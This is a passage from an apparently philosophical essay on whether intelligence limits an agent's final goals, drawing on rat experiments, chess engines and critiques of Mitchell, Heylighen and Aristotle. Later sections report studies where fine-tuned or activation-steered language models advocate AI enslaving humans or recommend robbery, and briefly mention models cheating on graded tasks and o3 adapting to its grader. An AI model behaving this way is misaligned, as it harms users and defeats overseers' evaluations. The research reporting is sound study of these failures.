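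In the second experiment, a metal rod wrapped in electrified wire stuck out of the wall, and the laser came on whenever a rat was within two centimetres of it. Control rats touched the rod once or twice, then kept away and often kicked bedding over it, as rats do with threats. The other rats kept coming back, taking five shocks on average on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third, and many of them chewed the rod. When Warlow and colleagues put a barrier in the way, all five rats they tested repeatedly climbed over it. In a different box with no rod, rats also worked to hear a sound that had accompanied their encounters with the rod.

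Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the experiment and found that stimulating only neurons with the D1 dopamine receptor was enough. The stimulated rats took about 14 shocks a session, compared with fewer than two for controls, and might have taken more if the experimenters hadn't removed any rat that reached 20. They took about two when the laser was off for a day, then more than 11 when it was turned back on.

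Several results suggest that the rats weren't touching the rod and accepting its shocks merely to get the laser. In the 2020 study, only 4 of 19 rats from the shock-rod group would work for the laser alone. More did in the 2025 study, but those that wouldn't still took about 14 shocks a session, compared with about 17 for those that would. (The groups were small, and the limit of 20 shocks could have hidden a larger difference.) The rats could also have received the laser without a shock by sitting close to the rod without touching it, but none did. When the rod gave the laser but no shock, the rats touched it no more often than controls did.

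Numbness doesn't explain the result well either. The rats still flinched at the shocks, and they began to avoid the rod soon after the laser stopped. They may not have wanted the pain itself. Warlow and colleagues saw some of them hold back a paw for a moment, as if to avoid a shock, before their fascination with the rod led them to move the paw too close. Both papers suggest that the rats wanted the rod, which happened to hurt them.

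This is the best case here for a new final goal. The rod met no bodily need and led to nothing else that the rats are known to have wanted. The goal lasted only as long as the stimulation, but hunger doesn't outlast its cause either. The rats also pursued the rod competently enough to get over a barrier to it, roughly as the content claim's critics would predict, although the tasks were easy and the sessions lasted 20 minutes or less.

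The laser failed to make a block of wood or the harmless rod attractive. Warlow and colleagues think it can increase the attraction only of things that already activate the brain's motivational circuits, whether pleasantly or unpleasantly. The effect also depended on the situation. When a tone signaled a foot shock that the rats couldn't escape, the same stimulation made them freeze for longer. In *Encoding and context-dependent control of reward consumption*, rats chose between alcohol and sugar solutions. Stimulating the central amygdala shifted their choices, but their existing preferences limited how far.

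The rats also kept their old goals, and still ate, drank and slept in their home cages. The shock rod experiment therefore supports the reading of the orthogonality thesis on which almost anything can be one of an agent's final goals, but it doesn't show whether a rat could function with the rod as its only final goal.

### Prepared learning and instinctive drift

Older experiments found firmer limits on what training can do. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats sweet water and set off a flash of light and a noise whenever they drank. They then shocked some of the rats and made others ill, for instance with X-rays. Afterwards, the shocked rats avoided water that came with the light and noise but still drank sweet water, while the rats that had been ill did the reverse.

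The rats must have noticed each cue, because each one worked with one of the punishments. They seem predisposed to associate tastes with illness and sights or sounds with pain, which makes sense for an animal that usually gets ill from something it ate. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* says that the original study lacked important controls, but that later research supplied them.

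This is a limit on means, however. All the rats already wanted to avoid both pain and illness, but they found it hard to learn which events led to which. An experimenter could still make a rat avoid bright, noisy water by using shock.

Breland and Breland (1961), in *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, describe something closer to a limit on which ends training can give an animal. Keller and Marian Breland trained more than 6,000 animals from 38 species for shows and advertisements, mostly by rewarding them with food. They taught a raccoon to put a coin in a metal box. When it had to deposit two coins before it was fed, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box without letting go, much as raccoons handle crayfish. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank and did so eagerly for weeks, but then began dropping the coins, rooting at them and tossing them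 in the air. One pig eventually took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and didn't earn enough food to live on.

Breland and Breland called this instinctive drift. The drift got worse when the animals were hungrier, which is hard to explain if rooting was just laziness. Rooting also delayed the food, so it wasn't a useful means of getting it. The pigs either wanted to root for its own sake or had a strong habit that hunger triggered, and in either case the training couldn't remove it. Something like the partial-content claim therefore looks plausible for pigs, because they brought a disposition of their own to whatever task the trainers set.

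The pig's rooting came from its own disposition. Raccoons rubbed, pigs rooted, and chickens scratched the floor or pounded plastic capsules as if they were seed pods. These differences match how each species feeds, and there is no sign that they depend on its intelligence. A child can put coins in a piggy bank without feeling any need to wash them. If intelligence required these drives, an agent should do worse without them, but drifting toward these behaviors made the animals worse at their tasks.

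Even a limit common to every species could come from animals' shared evolutionary history and not from intelligence, and we would need to study capable agents without that history to tell which. The rats' prepared learning does suggest one reason any learner might need something built in. An animal that suspected every sight, sound and taste equally would have to be poisoned many more times before it found the cause. But this is a reason to have built-in expectations about what causes what, and an agent could have those whatever it wanted.

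## How arguments pass from needing emotion to having particular ends

Several writers on artificial intelligence cite Damasio's patients, or the neuroscience of emotion more generally, in arguments about what machines could be like. Some conclude that a machine without emotions could not act. Others conclude that a machine could not have a goal as odd as making paperclips, a conclusion that needs much more support. Numbering the steps of an argument makes it easier to find where an author switches from defending one claim to defending another.

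### Mitchell on pure rationality

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI. The last is that intelligence is all in the brain. She cites research against this from embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on the body. Some of this research suggests that abstract thought uses the brain's maps of the body, and that people understand abstract concepts partly through physical metaphors, as when we say that prices rise. She adds the related idea that emotions and even the "irrational" biases of social life help to make intelligence possible.

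She then criticises Bostrom's paperclip maximiser and a thought experiment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell. In Russell's story, a superintelligent climate control system has the job of lowering carbon dioxide levels and decides that the solution is to get rid of all the people. Mitchell thinks that such stories rely on "pure rationality", separate from the emotions and cultural biases that shape both our thinking and our objectives. Her argument seems to run as follows:

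1. In people, intelligence is part of a closely connected system that includes emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense.
2. Nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the possibility of separating intelligence from the rest.
3. So a superintelligent machine would probably have emotions, desires and common sense too.
4. So it could not have just any final goal, such as making paperclips.

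Mitchell asserts only the first two steps. She concludes that it is "not at all clear that these attributes can be separated", a weaker conclusion than either of the others. But she directs it at Bostrom's claim that intelligence and goals are orthogonal, and it counts against that claim only if something like the last two steps follows.

Step 3 extends the claim from people to every possible intelligent system. Psychologists and neuroscientists study people and other animals, so they would probably have found no intelligence without emotion even if a machine could be intelligent without it. The lack of support that Mitchell points to is therefore only weak evidence that intelligence can't be separated from emotion.

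Step 4 makes another change, from having emotions and desires to having particular ones. Two things can be inseparable and still vary independently. Nobody can speak without an accent, for example, but people can say the same sentence in any accent. Similarly, even if intelligence requires desires, it might be compatible with almost any desires.

Mitchell also objects that the machines in these stories lack basic common sense. But Russell's climate system need not lack it. It could understand that its designers wanted people to survive and still not care, just as Dung's superintelligence might answer moral questions very well without caring about morality.

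One reader who agreed with much of the paper replied that AI systems may well have emotions, cultural biases, a sense of self and common sense, but that sociopaths have all of these, and we would not want a sociopath with superhuman intelligence. The reader also thought the body's role in human emotions fell well short of showing that a system without a body could not develop its own. The sociopath example is a good answer to anyone who expects these traits to make a machine safe. It does less to support the orthogonality thesis, because sociopaths presumably want money, comfort and status much as other people do. They show that human ends vary, but not nearly widely enough to include a devotion to paperclips.

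Mitchell clarified her position in a later Quanta Magazine column, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* There she describes the imagined superintelligence as having no goals of its own and "waiting for goals to be inserted by humans". She thinks it much more likely that people could not easily insert goals into a generally intelligent system, and that its goals would have to develop, as ours do, through its own social and cultural upbringing.

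This may be right, but it concerns how an AI would get its goals. Bostrom's thesis is about which goals can be combined with which levels of intelligence, however an agent acquired them. Upbringing can also lead to different results, even among siblings. And if developers can't easily insert goals, they will have trouble inserting good ones, which is a large part of why people worry about AI. OpenAI's o3 may be an example of this difficulty, since its behaviour came to depend more and more on what it believed about its grader.

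Mitchell (2024), writing in *Science*, adds that a person's goals come from both innate needs and the surrounding culture. She also says that greater intelligence gives us more insight into other people's intentions and the effects of our actions, so we can adjust what we do. This is true, but con artists use the same insight to adjust what they do. She is also unsure whether AI research will resemble the study of human minds or something closer to astrobiology, which has to make predictions about life that nobody has ever seen. If it is more like astrobiology, her argument is weaker, because we can infer much less about machines from how people acquire goals.

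### "Caring Machines"

In 2015 the website Edge asked nearly 200 people what they thought about machines that think. One of the answers, Edge's *Caring Machines*, argues directly from Elliot's case:

1. After his surgery, Elliot kept his memory, vocabulary and mathematical reasoning but lost his emotional capacities, and he could no longer make decisions.
2. Making a decision requires wanting one outcome more than another.
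3. Wanting is fundamentally emotional, and consists in a feeling.
4. So a machine that cannot feel cannot make decisions, however well it thinks.
5. So we have nothing to fear from machines that think unless they can also feel.

Step 2 is close to the modest version of the mechanism claim, that an agent needs some kind of evaluation. Step 3 replaces evaluation with felt emotion. In support, the essay describes how people come to feel the pang of wanting something. Circuits deep in the brain, particularly the amygdala and the nucleus accumbens, respond to signs of good or bad outcomes and pass the information to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which settles on a choice. But this shows only how human brains evaluate options. A chess program also compares moves and picks one, and there is little reason to think it feels a pang.

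The author could reply that a chess program doesn't really want anything, and so doesn't really decide. That would save step 4 but weaken step 5, because a machine could do a great deal of harm through whatever process the chess program uses instead of deciding.

Elliot is also a poor model for the unfeeling machine, which the author expects to remain "forever bedbound", like a person so severely depressed that they no longer expect any pleasure. Elliot put his savings into a business with a disreputable partner, so a machine like him would be erratic but not inactive. Laplane's patients, who could sit for hours doing nothing, fit the description much better. Yet Schmidt and colleagues found that such patients' skin still responded to the amount of money at stake, so a loss of feeling may not explain why they did so little.

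*Spock's Dirty Little Secret*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, also draws on Damasio and puts the point more bluntly: "you can't have a purpose, without an emotion." The post counts somatic markers as emotions even when they are momentary and unconscious. With emotion defined that broadly, the claim is close to the truism Sloman complained about, that action needs motivation. A commenter similarly called the post's claim that reasoning needs emotion false or meaningless, depending on what "emotion" means, and added that people with damage to the brain's emotional centres can still tell truth from falsehood.

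As an example of a being without emotion, the post's author describes Kai, an undead assassin in a science-fiction series who has no goals of his own and mostly does what people ask. He will sleep in his freezer or go on a killing spree, with no preference for either. Something in Kai must turn requests into action, so he has a kind of motivational system, but other people choose its goals. He can still act, and people would have plenty to fear from him.

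Neither author concludes that an agent must have particular ends, and the last paragraph of the Edge essay implies that it need not have them. The author writes that sharks and dolphins can both feel, but only dolphins can feel for others, so anyone who builds machines with feelings must also give them the ability to care. That advice would be unnecessary if feelings always came with the same ends.

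### Emotions as a value function

Sutskever drew a more cautious lesson from a similar patient. He told Patel that perhaps emotions modulate the human value function in a way "that's hardcoded by evolution", and that people may need this to be effective. To explain what a value function is, he gave the example of a chess player who loses a piece and knows at once, without finishing the game, that she has made a mistake. This early warning saves time, but he does not think it is essential.

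None of this implies that an AI must want any particular thing. A player trying to lose could use the same kind of estimate and count each lost piece as progress. Sutskever also mentioned that a built-in feeling can guide people badly, as hunger does in a world with too much food.

Later in the interview he did recommend an end. He would like companies to build AI that cares about sentient life, but he treated this as something they would have to achieve. He suspected that it would be easier to give an AI this goal than the goal of caring about human life alone, partly because the AI would be sentient too, and partly because the most efficient way to model others may be to use the circuit that models oneself. He also warned that people might not like what a sufficiently powerful system did if it pursued such a goal single-mindedly.

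Patel was unsure whether to call emotion a value function or a reward function, and the answer matters. Without its learned values, the agent in the corridor wandered at random, but it kept its final goal until the reward was removed. If Elliot lost something like a value function, anyone who concludes from his case that agents need the same final goals as people has mistaken a value function for a reward function.

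This mistake is easy to make with emotions, because whether something counts as an estimate or an end can depend on whose goal we have in mind. Sweet foods gave our ancestors calories, which helped them survive and have children. If we treat descendants as the reward, a liking for sweetness is a crude estimate of it, hardcoded by evolution. But a child eating a toffee is not trying to have descendants. She wants the toffee because it is sweet, so for her sweetness is part of the reward. If we describe it this way, evolution did give her a particular end, but it doesn't follow that any other process would have had to give her the same one.

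Sutskever finds it mysterious how evolution gave people ends as complicated as being in good standing with others. The genome could wire a smell sensor to the neurons that produce dopamine, but nobody has a sensor for social standing, and the brain has to do a lot of processing to work it out. He considered whether the genome might mark a location in the brain where activity counts as good, but rejected the idea because some people lose half of their brain in childhood and all the usual regions end up in the remaining half. Evidently an end can attach to something that the brain must first learn to recognise. Until someone knows how this works, it is hard to tell whether the same mechanism could attach an end to anything at all.

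### Four mistakes

None of these authors argues all the way from brain damage to a universal set of ends. Someone who combined their arguments carelessly might do so in four steps, each of which contains a different mistake:

1. Elliot's injury ruined his choices, so it must have taken away his ends. (This takes a value function for a reward function.)
2. An agent without ends is helpless, so an agent needs feelings. (This moves from evaluation to felt emotion.)
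3. Every intelligent creature we know of has feelings that give it ends, so every possible intelligent agent must have them. (This generalises from one evolved lineage to all possible agents.)
4. Every intelligent agent therefore has some end, so there is some end that every intelligent agent has. (This is the quantifier shift.)

Correcting one of the mistakes does not correct the others, and small doubts about each step add up. Someone who thinks each of the four steps has a 70% chance of holding, given the steps before it, should give the whole argument about a 24% chance of holding.

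Generalising from one lineage is probably the main reason the conclusion looks plausible, because the examples seem so numerous. But mammals inherited much of their emotional machinery from common ancestors, so thousands of species may amount to little more than one independent observation. In the same way, Spanish, Italian and French have similar words for "hand" because they inherited them from Latin, which is not evidence that every possible language needs a word like *mano*.

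The AI researcher Joscha Bach avoids this mistake in his answer to the same Edge question. Bensinger (2015), in *What to think about machines that think*, quotes his view that intelligence is a toolbox for reaching a given goal and "does not entail motives and goals by itself". Bach attributes the human desires for self-preservation and power to primate evolution, and expects artificial minds to start with the motives of the organisations and people who use them. He doesn't prove that intelligence could work without the drives we inherited, but if evolution explains why we have them, our having them is only weak evidence that intelligence requires them.

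Each author's argument would become valid with a further premise, although the premise may be hard to defend.

| Argument | Where the claim changes | What would make it valid |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, read as an argument against the orthogonality thesis | From people to all intelligent systems, and from having emotions to having particular ends | Every intelligent system must join thought to emotion much as people do, and no system that does so could have an end like making paperclips. |
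| Edge | From evaluation to feeling | Nothing without feelings can rank outcomes and act on the ranking. |
| *Spock's Dirty Little Secret* | Nowhere, if "emotion" covers any evaluation | Nothing further on the broad meaning. If emotions have to be felt, it needs the same premise as the Edge essay. |
| Sutskever, in conversation with Patel | Nowhere, since he only suggests that people need emotions to be effective | Nothing further. To reach the content claim, he would have to add that emotions supply ends as well as estimates, and that every effective agent needs the same ones. |

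Mitchell comes closest to the content claim but does not state it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* goes further by adding its own premise that values determine what an intelligent system considers in the first place.

### The same charge against Aristotle

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether Aristotle committed the quantifier shift fallacy. In *On some alleged quantifier shift fallacies, Part III*, Feser (2011) discusses Harry Gensler's claim, in a logic textbook, that Aristotle argued that because every agent acts for an end, there must be one end for which every agent acts. This inference is almost exactly the step from the mechanism claim to the content claim. Feser asks whether Aristotle's text has to be read this way.

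Aristotle begins the *Nicomachean Ethics* by observing that every art, inquiry, action and choice seems to aim at some good. He then says that people have therefore nobly declared that "the good is that at which all things aim". Green (2015), in *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift*, explains that critics find here a move from "every action aims at some good" to "all actions aim at one good".

One answer, described in the 2007 blog post *Interlude on Nic. Eth. I.1*, is that the declaration defines goodness as whatever anything aims at. This definition doesn't imply that everything aims at the same thing, just as defining the winner of a race as the person who finishes first doesn't imply that the same person wins every race. Aristotle is also reporting, with approval, what other people have said, which helps his case.

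The other passage, in the next chapter, is harder to explain. Aristotle writes that if we desire some end for its own sake and everything else for the sake of it, and if we do not choose everything for the sake of something else, then this end must be the chief good. He gives the last condition because, if we did choose everything that way, the process would go on to infinity and our desire would be "empty and vain".

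A saddler makes a bridle so that a soldier can ride, and the soldier rides to win the battle. A pharmacist grinds a root to make a medicine, and the medicine is for the patient's health. Each chain has to stop somewhere if desire is not to be empty, but one can stop at victory and the other at health. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe accused Aristotle of passing from "all chains must stop somewhere" to "there is somewhere where all chains must stop". *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2* gives Terence Irwin's comparison with roads, which can all end somewhere without all ending in the same place.

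Whether the accusation is fair depends on how the two conditions are related. If Aristotle argues against infinite chains in order to prove that there is one final end, he commits the fallacy. If both are only conditions, he says what the chief good would be if they held, without inferring that there is a single end. The repeated "if" favours this second reading, and *The Argument for a Final End in Nicomachean Ethics 1. 1-2* (2026) also holds that Anscombe's objection attacks an argument that Aristotle does not make. But on this reading he still needs to give a reason to think that the single end exists.

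Other defenders repair different parts of the argument. *Revisiting the Boy-and-Girl Fallacy at Nicomachean Ethics I 2* (2021) proposes that the argument is valid if we read its conclusion as one manuscript suggests. Coren (2018), in *Making Sense of the Sentence*, focuses on the claim that endless chains would make desire futile. He thinks it appears false as it stands but becomes plausible as a claim about ordinary human lives and psychology. Even if that narrower claim is true, it would not tell us much about non-human agents.

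W. F. R. Hardie, an Oxford philosopher, took Aristotle to hold that every man "has, or should have, a single end". This phrase combines advice with a claim about psychology. Aristotle does go on to compare us to archers, who are more likely to hit a mark if they have one to aim at, but people could ignore the advice to have a single end. The psychological claim that everyone already has one is doubtful, since most people seem to care about several things for their own sake.

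Even if each person had a single end, it need not be the same one for everyone. A violinist might do everything for the sake of music and a winemaker for the sake of her vineyard. To show that everyone shares one end, Aristotle needs another premise, and he looks for it in happiness, or *eudaimonia*. He says that nearly everyone calls the highest good happiness, but that people disagree about what it is, some choosing pleasure and others wealth or honour. A miser and a glutton could agree that they want happiness above all without either changing what he does with his money.

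## Whether values must filter what an intelligent system considers

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, published in August 2026, Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argues that no agent can cope with the number of things it could do unless its values narrow them down. This argument links intelligence to values without relying on feelings or a shared idea of happiness. If he is right, some goals would be incompatible with great intelligence, even in a machine that felt nothing.

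### Too many possibilities to examine

Heylighen illustrates the problem with chess, an example he takes from the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and colleagues. A player has about 30 possible moves at each turn and a game lasts about 60 turns, which makes 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. That is more than the number of particles in the universe. A language model that writes a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers. In the world of objects and people, there is no limit to what could happen next.

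AI researchers and philosophers call this the frame problem. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) describes versions of it from two philosophers. Daniel Dennett asked how a creature with many beliefs can keep them roughly true each time it acts. Jerry Fodor compared the difficulty to "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". For example, someone who moves a lamp has to consider the cable but not the price of tea. Thinking only about what is relevant helps only if the agent can identify it without checking everything.

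Heylighen's solution is that values act as relevance filters. An animal's eyes pick out food and danger and largely ignore the background. A bitter taste makes it spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Damasio's somatic markers, which narrow a person's options before she starts to reason, would be another example. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In a realistic world, no agent can examine every course of action open to it.
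2. So it needs something that picks out the few worth considering.
3. Only values can do this across many different kinds of problem.
4. So intelligence cannot work separately from values.
5. So an agent that judged everything by its effect on a single goal, such as the number of paperclips, could not be intelligent enough to threaten us.

To support the third step, Heylighen points out that most rules of thumb work for only one kind of problem. About the only general one is hill-climbing, or repeatedly making whichever next move looks best. That requires estimating how good each move is, and he thinks such estimates have to come from a value system.

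For the last step, he imagines the paperclip maximiser listing everything that might get in its way, such as hurricanes, rust, termites, sunspots and nesting birds. It would need a plan for each, and the plans would interfere with one another. Replacing wood with metal to avoid termites, for example, would make rust a bigger problem. No amount of computing power would let it finish. He thinks animals adapt well because they have many partly conflicting values. When a twig cracks, fear can take over and make an approaching animal flee, whereas an agent obsessed with one goal would be too rigid.

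The first two steps are right, but the fifth would rule out far too much. A charity that wants to end malaria can't list every possible obstacle, and the people who run an ordinary paperclip factory deal with rust without having tried to list everything that could go wrong. The argument shows that nothing can perfectly maximise an open-ended goal, good or bad, but Bostrom's thesis requires only that agents can be very good at pursuing strange goals. An agent also doesn't need a second final goal to respond to the cracking twig, since one that cared only about paperclips would have reason to run from anything that might stop it making them.

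The third and fourth steps depend on what "values" means. Heylighen defines them as systematic preferences, or criteria for rating some options above others. By this definition, a chess player's habit of looking at checks first is a value, even though she doesn't want checks for their own sake. Unsurprisingly, intelligence needs values in this sense. But the orthogonality thesis is about final goals, so a critic would have to show that a good filter requires particular final goals. The agent in the corridor is a small counterexample, because the same learning rule gave it a filter suited to whichever end of the corridor held the reward.

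### The value of a rook

Chess programs face the problem that Heylighen describes and still beat every human player. A filter alone would not be enough, because a program that considered only three of the 30 moves at each turn would still have about 4 × 10²⁸ sequences to examine. So programs also stop looking ahead after a limited number of moves. As *Chess AI* (2021) explains, they then apply an evaluation function, which estimates which side is better off. In older versions of Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, programmers wrote this function by hand from concepts such as the position and activity of the pieces.

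The estimates also let a program skip most of the sequences within its range. Once it finds one reply that makes a move worse than another move it could play, it can ignore all other replies to that move. Looking six moves ahead, three for each side, would normally require examining 729 million sequences. If the program looks at the best moves first, it needs to examine only about 54,000. This shortcut works the same way whatever the estimates measure.

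In antichess, the aim is to lose. According to Pav (2025), in *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants*, the board and the pieces are the same as in chess, but a player wins by having no legal move on her turn, either because she has lost all her pieces or because her remaining pawns are stuck. She must capture if she can, and the king is an ordinary piece that her opponent can take. One version of Stockfish plays both games, and its source code assigns these values to the pieces:

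| Piece | Chess, middle of the game | Antichess, middle of the game | Chess, late in the game | Antichess, late in the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 124 | −108 | 206 | −165 |
| Knight | 781 | −155 | 854 | 194 |
| Bishop | 825 | −270 | 915 | 133 |
| Rook | 1,276 | −472 | 1,380 | 56 |
| Queen | 2,538 | −114 | 2,682 | −218 |

Suppose that in the middle of a game White captures a rook and loses a bishop in return. In chess, White gains 1,276 and loses 825, so the exchange is worth +451 to White. In antichess, losing the rook gains Black 472 and losing the bishop gains White only 270, so the exchange is worth −202 to White. The program can predict the exchange equally well in both games, but it should try to bring the exchange about in chess and avoid it in antichess.

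Fairy-Stockfish, a related program that plays many chess variants, has a simpler method. For antichess it takes each piece's usual value, shrinks it and puts a minus sign in front. But antichess isn't just chess with the signs reversed. Late in the game, the table gives knights, bishops and rooks positive values again, probably because a player with only slow pieces has little control over what she has to capture. Pav found much the same for rooks and bishops in games between people on the website Lichess. An extra rook was a handicap worth about 80 rating points some seven moves into the game and an advantage worth about 98 after 47 moves. (Knights were a handicap throughout, which disagrees with the table.)

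Heylighen is therefore right that filters and goals have to fit each other. An antichess player who valued pieces as a chess player does would hoard them and lose. But someone who changes the goal can change the filter to match. The programmers tuned the piece values for antichess automatically, using games the engine played against itself, and then checked that the new version beat the old one.

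A program can even generate evidence about what matters without starting with a useful filter. In *Comments on piece values*, ubdip replaced Stockfish's evaluation with random numbers but left its search unchanged. The engine could still recognise checkmate a few moves away, but otherwise could not tell good positions from bad ones. ubdip then used the results of its games to estimate how much each piece had helped to win. A queen was worth 5.1 pawns, a rook 3.6, a bishop 2.2 and a knight 1.8. These values are imprecise but in the right order, even though the engine had only the rules and the goal to work with.

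A filter may also remain largely intact when the goal changes. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) describes a neural network that had learned to evaluate ordinary chess positions. Further training adapted it to a rule under which White loses if the position repeats, while preserving its general knowledge of chess. This rule change is much smaller than the change from chess to antichess.

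### From games to open-ended tasks

Some of the writers Heylighen draws on would say that chess is a poor test. In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), the biologist Johannes Jaeger argues that organisms live in a "large world" far beyond their grasp, whereas algorithms live in a small world with only one frame. On his view, a chess program doesn't solve the problem of relevance because it never faces that problem. Antichess is an even smaller world than chess. As Pav notes, compulsory captures often leave a player with few options, and a large computer search has proved that White can always win by first moving the king's pawn one square.

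Jaeger thinks that nothing is relevant to an algorithm in itself, because an algorithm doesn't have to keep itself alive. *Closing the Loop* (2024) reports that he, Vervaeke and others went further in 2024, holding that no algorithm can fully capture how organisms pick out what is relevant. It objects that they consider only conventional kinds of computer. If they are right, their conclusion applies to machines with kind goals as much as to machines whose goal is to make paperclips, so it doesn't support the idea that intelligence brings good values. Their conclusion also conflicts with Heylighen's own view that language models do focus on what is relevant. These models answer open-ended requests on almost any subject, which would be hard to explain if they couldn't pick out what is relevant.

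*Realize What Matters* (2026) is more optimistic about computers and turns Vervaeke's theory into principles for organising large amounts of text. According to the paper, Vervaeke and his colleagues hold that what is relevant depends on our goals, but that goals alone don't determine it, because we also find out what is relevant by continually interacting with our surroundings.

What an agent notices depends on its goals, which helps the case for the orthogonality thesis. A florist looking at a shop window notices the lilies, while a burglar looking at the same window notices the lock. Neither filter is better in general, and an agent that wanted paperclips would presumably need one that picks out wire.

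The need for interaction is a bigger difficulty. A chess engine can learn which early signs matter by playing millions of games to the end, and in chess, learned filters have overtaken the ones people wrote. *PAWN* (2026) reports that AlphaZero beat Stockfish in the late 2010s with an evaluation learned through reinforcement learning, and that the original Stockfish would probably not win one game in 100 against the latest version, which also uses a learned evaluation. But nobody can run a country's economy to the end a million times. In open-ended tasks, where trial and error is slow and sometimes disastrous, a system may have to learn from people what deserves attention, and may pick up their values at the same time.

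This is the best version of Heylighen's argument, because it challenges a step that defenders of the thesis usually take for granted. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) quotes Yudkowsky's recipe for a paperclip-seeking agent, in which one takes a system that can answer the purely factual question of which actions would lead to how many paperclips and builds the agent by "hooking up that answer to motor output". If a system could learn to answer that question only by absorbing human values, the recipe would be incomplete.

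Heylighen thinks language models work this way. A model writes one word at a time, so for a 500-word answer it rates 10,000 words 500 times, or five million in all, instead of comparing 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers. It chooses words that would plausibly come next in human writing, and since people mostly write what their readers will find acceptable, plausible continuations tend to be decent as well as relevant. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly say that it is wrong. He concludes that these models don't separate knowledge from values.

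But in his own example of a model designing a paperclip factory, the request determines most of what the model considers. The model looks for machinery and materials because someone asked about paperclips, and would look for rhymes if asked for a lullaby. This filter changes with the task, while human norms stay the same and exclude ideas such as using people as raw material. Researchers need to test whether the model could still find what is relevant if those norms changed.

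### Changing a language model's values

Jan Betley and colleagues came close to running this test in 2025, though they were not testing Heylighen's argument. They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answered ordinary questions helpfully, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code. In each example, the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and didn't mention it.

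None of the examples were about politics, money or the future of humanity. But when the researchers asked about these subjects afterwards, the model sometimes wrote that AIs should enslave humans, or recommended robbery to a user who needed money quickly. On eight selected questions, it gave answers like these about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. In a 2026 paper, the same group reported a rate of about 50% with a newer model, GPT-4.1.

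Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. They also trained one model on secure code, and another on the same flawed code but with the user explaining that it was for a computer security class. Both models behaved almost normally, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the change. It seems to have mattered that the assistant in the original examples was doing something harmful to an unsuspecting user.

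According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the effect differs from a jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to ignore its rules, because the altered model may still refuse directly harmful requests. In work published in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports. A single rank-1 adapter, a very small addition to the network that shifts its processing in one direction, was enough to produce it. In their experiments, 99% of the altered models' answers were coherent, compared with 67% in earlier work.

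Robbery is terrible advice, but out of an astronomical number of possible texts, the model still produced one about getting money quickly, which was the question. That counts against Heylighen's claim that knowledge and values are inseparable in language models, because the model gave relevant answers even when they were no longer decent. But coherence is a fairly low standard, since a model that answers short questions sensibly could still have become worse at planning a long project. The evidence is also limited because most of GPT-4o's answers to the eight questions were still acceptable.

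As the title of *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* indicates, one can also produce the effect without further training, by adding a pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs. This leaves the network's weights, where it stores what it has learned, exactly as they were. (Too strong a push can still garble its answers.)

The results also support Heylighen in one respect, because the values changed together. GPT-4o began recommending robbery after it was trained to write insecure code, though nobody had trained it to do so. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that narrow fine-tuning shifted models' internal activity in similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions. They also tried different learning schedules to look for a model that had learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better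 elsewhere, and found no strong example. Human values seem to enter these models as a connected set, as one would expect if the models had learned them from people whose traits tend to go together.

The connections may be looser than this suggests. Zhang and colleagues describe the misalignment as broad but uneven, and they could partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers by examining the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. In 2026 Soligo and colleagues kept the misalignment narrow by penalising the model for changing its answers on other subjects. The Anthropic model that learned to cheat on graded tasks behaved no worse than usual on unrelated ethical tests.

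Heylighen also describes the training data too favorably. He thinks it highly unlikely that the texts include plans for murder, theft or the overthrow of a government, but people write crime novels, war histories and propaganda. To predict these well, a model has to learn how swindlers and tyrants talk. A model that absorbs human values from text learns what many different people value, including some very unpleasant people, and fine-tuning can apparently change which of them it resembles.

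The altered models, however, recommended crimes and praised domination, which are familiar human vices, and none became devoted to paperclips. Like the example of sociopaths, these experiments do not show whether a system that learned from people could have a goal unlike anything people want.

### An impossible goal or an unlikely one

To prove that a paperclip maximiser is impossible, Heylighen would have to show that no filter suited to making paperclips could work without other final goals. Chess and antichess make this doubtful, as does the example of a paperclip factory manager. She knows which suppliers, machines and regulations to pay attention to, and a machine could learn this from her as a set of facts about paperclips. Like the members of Armstrong's society, she has other goals too, but the frame problem doesn't show that an agent needs any goal besides making paperclips.

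Heylighen ends by warning that if people let AI agents copy themselves and the copies varied, selection could favour agents whose values conflict with ours, and their intelligence would make them much more dangerous than a computer virus. So he accepts that a system could be intelligent and still have values opposed to those of the people it learned from, which fits poorly with a claim of impossibility.

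His argument is stronger as a prediction. Developers now give models most of their general knowledge by training them on human writing, so the models will probably pick up human norms too. But training GPT-4o on just 6,000 examples of flawed code changed many of its answers, and developers train their models much more heavily than that after the first stage. How far a finished system keeps the values it absorbed from human writing depends largely on what that later training rewards.

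## Whether any working motivational system has some ends built in

A filter for relevance can serve many goals, as the chess and antichess programs show, but other parts of a motivational system may be less flexible. Perhaps nothing can matter to an agent that doesn't have to keep itself going. Perhaps no agent can learn much unless it wants to explore. Or perhaps an agent's body favours some goals before the agent has learned anything. If any of these is true, there may be limits on the ends an agent can have.

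### Self-maintenance
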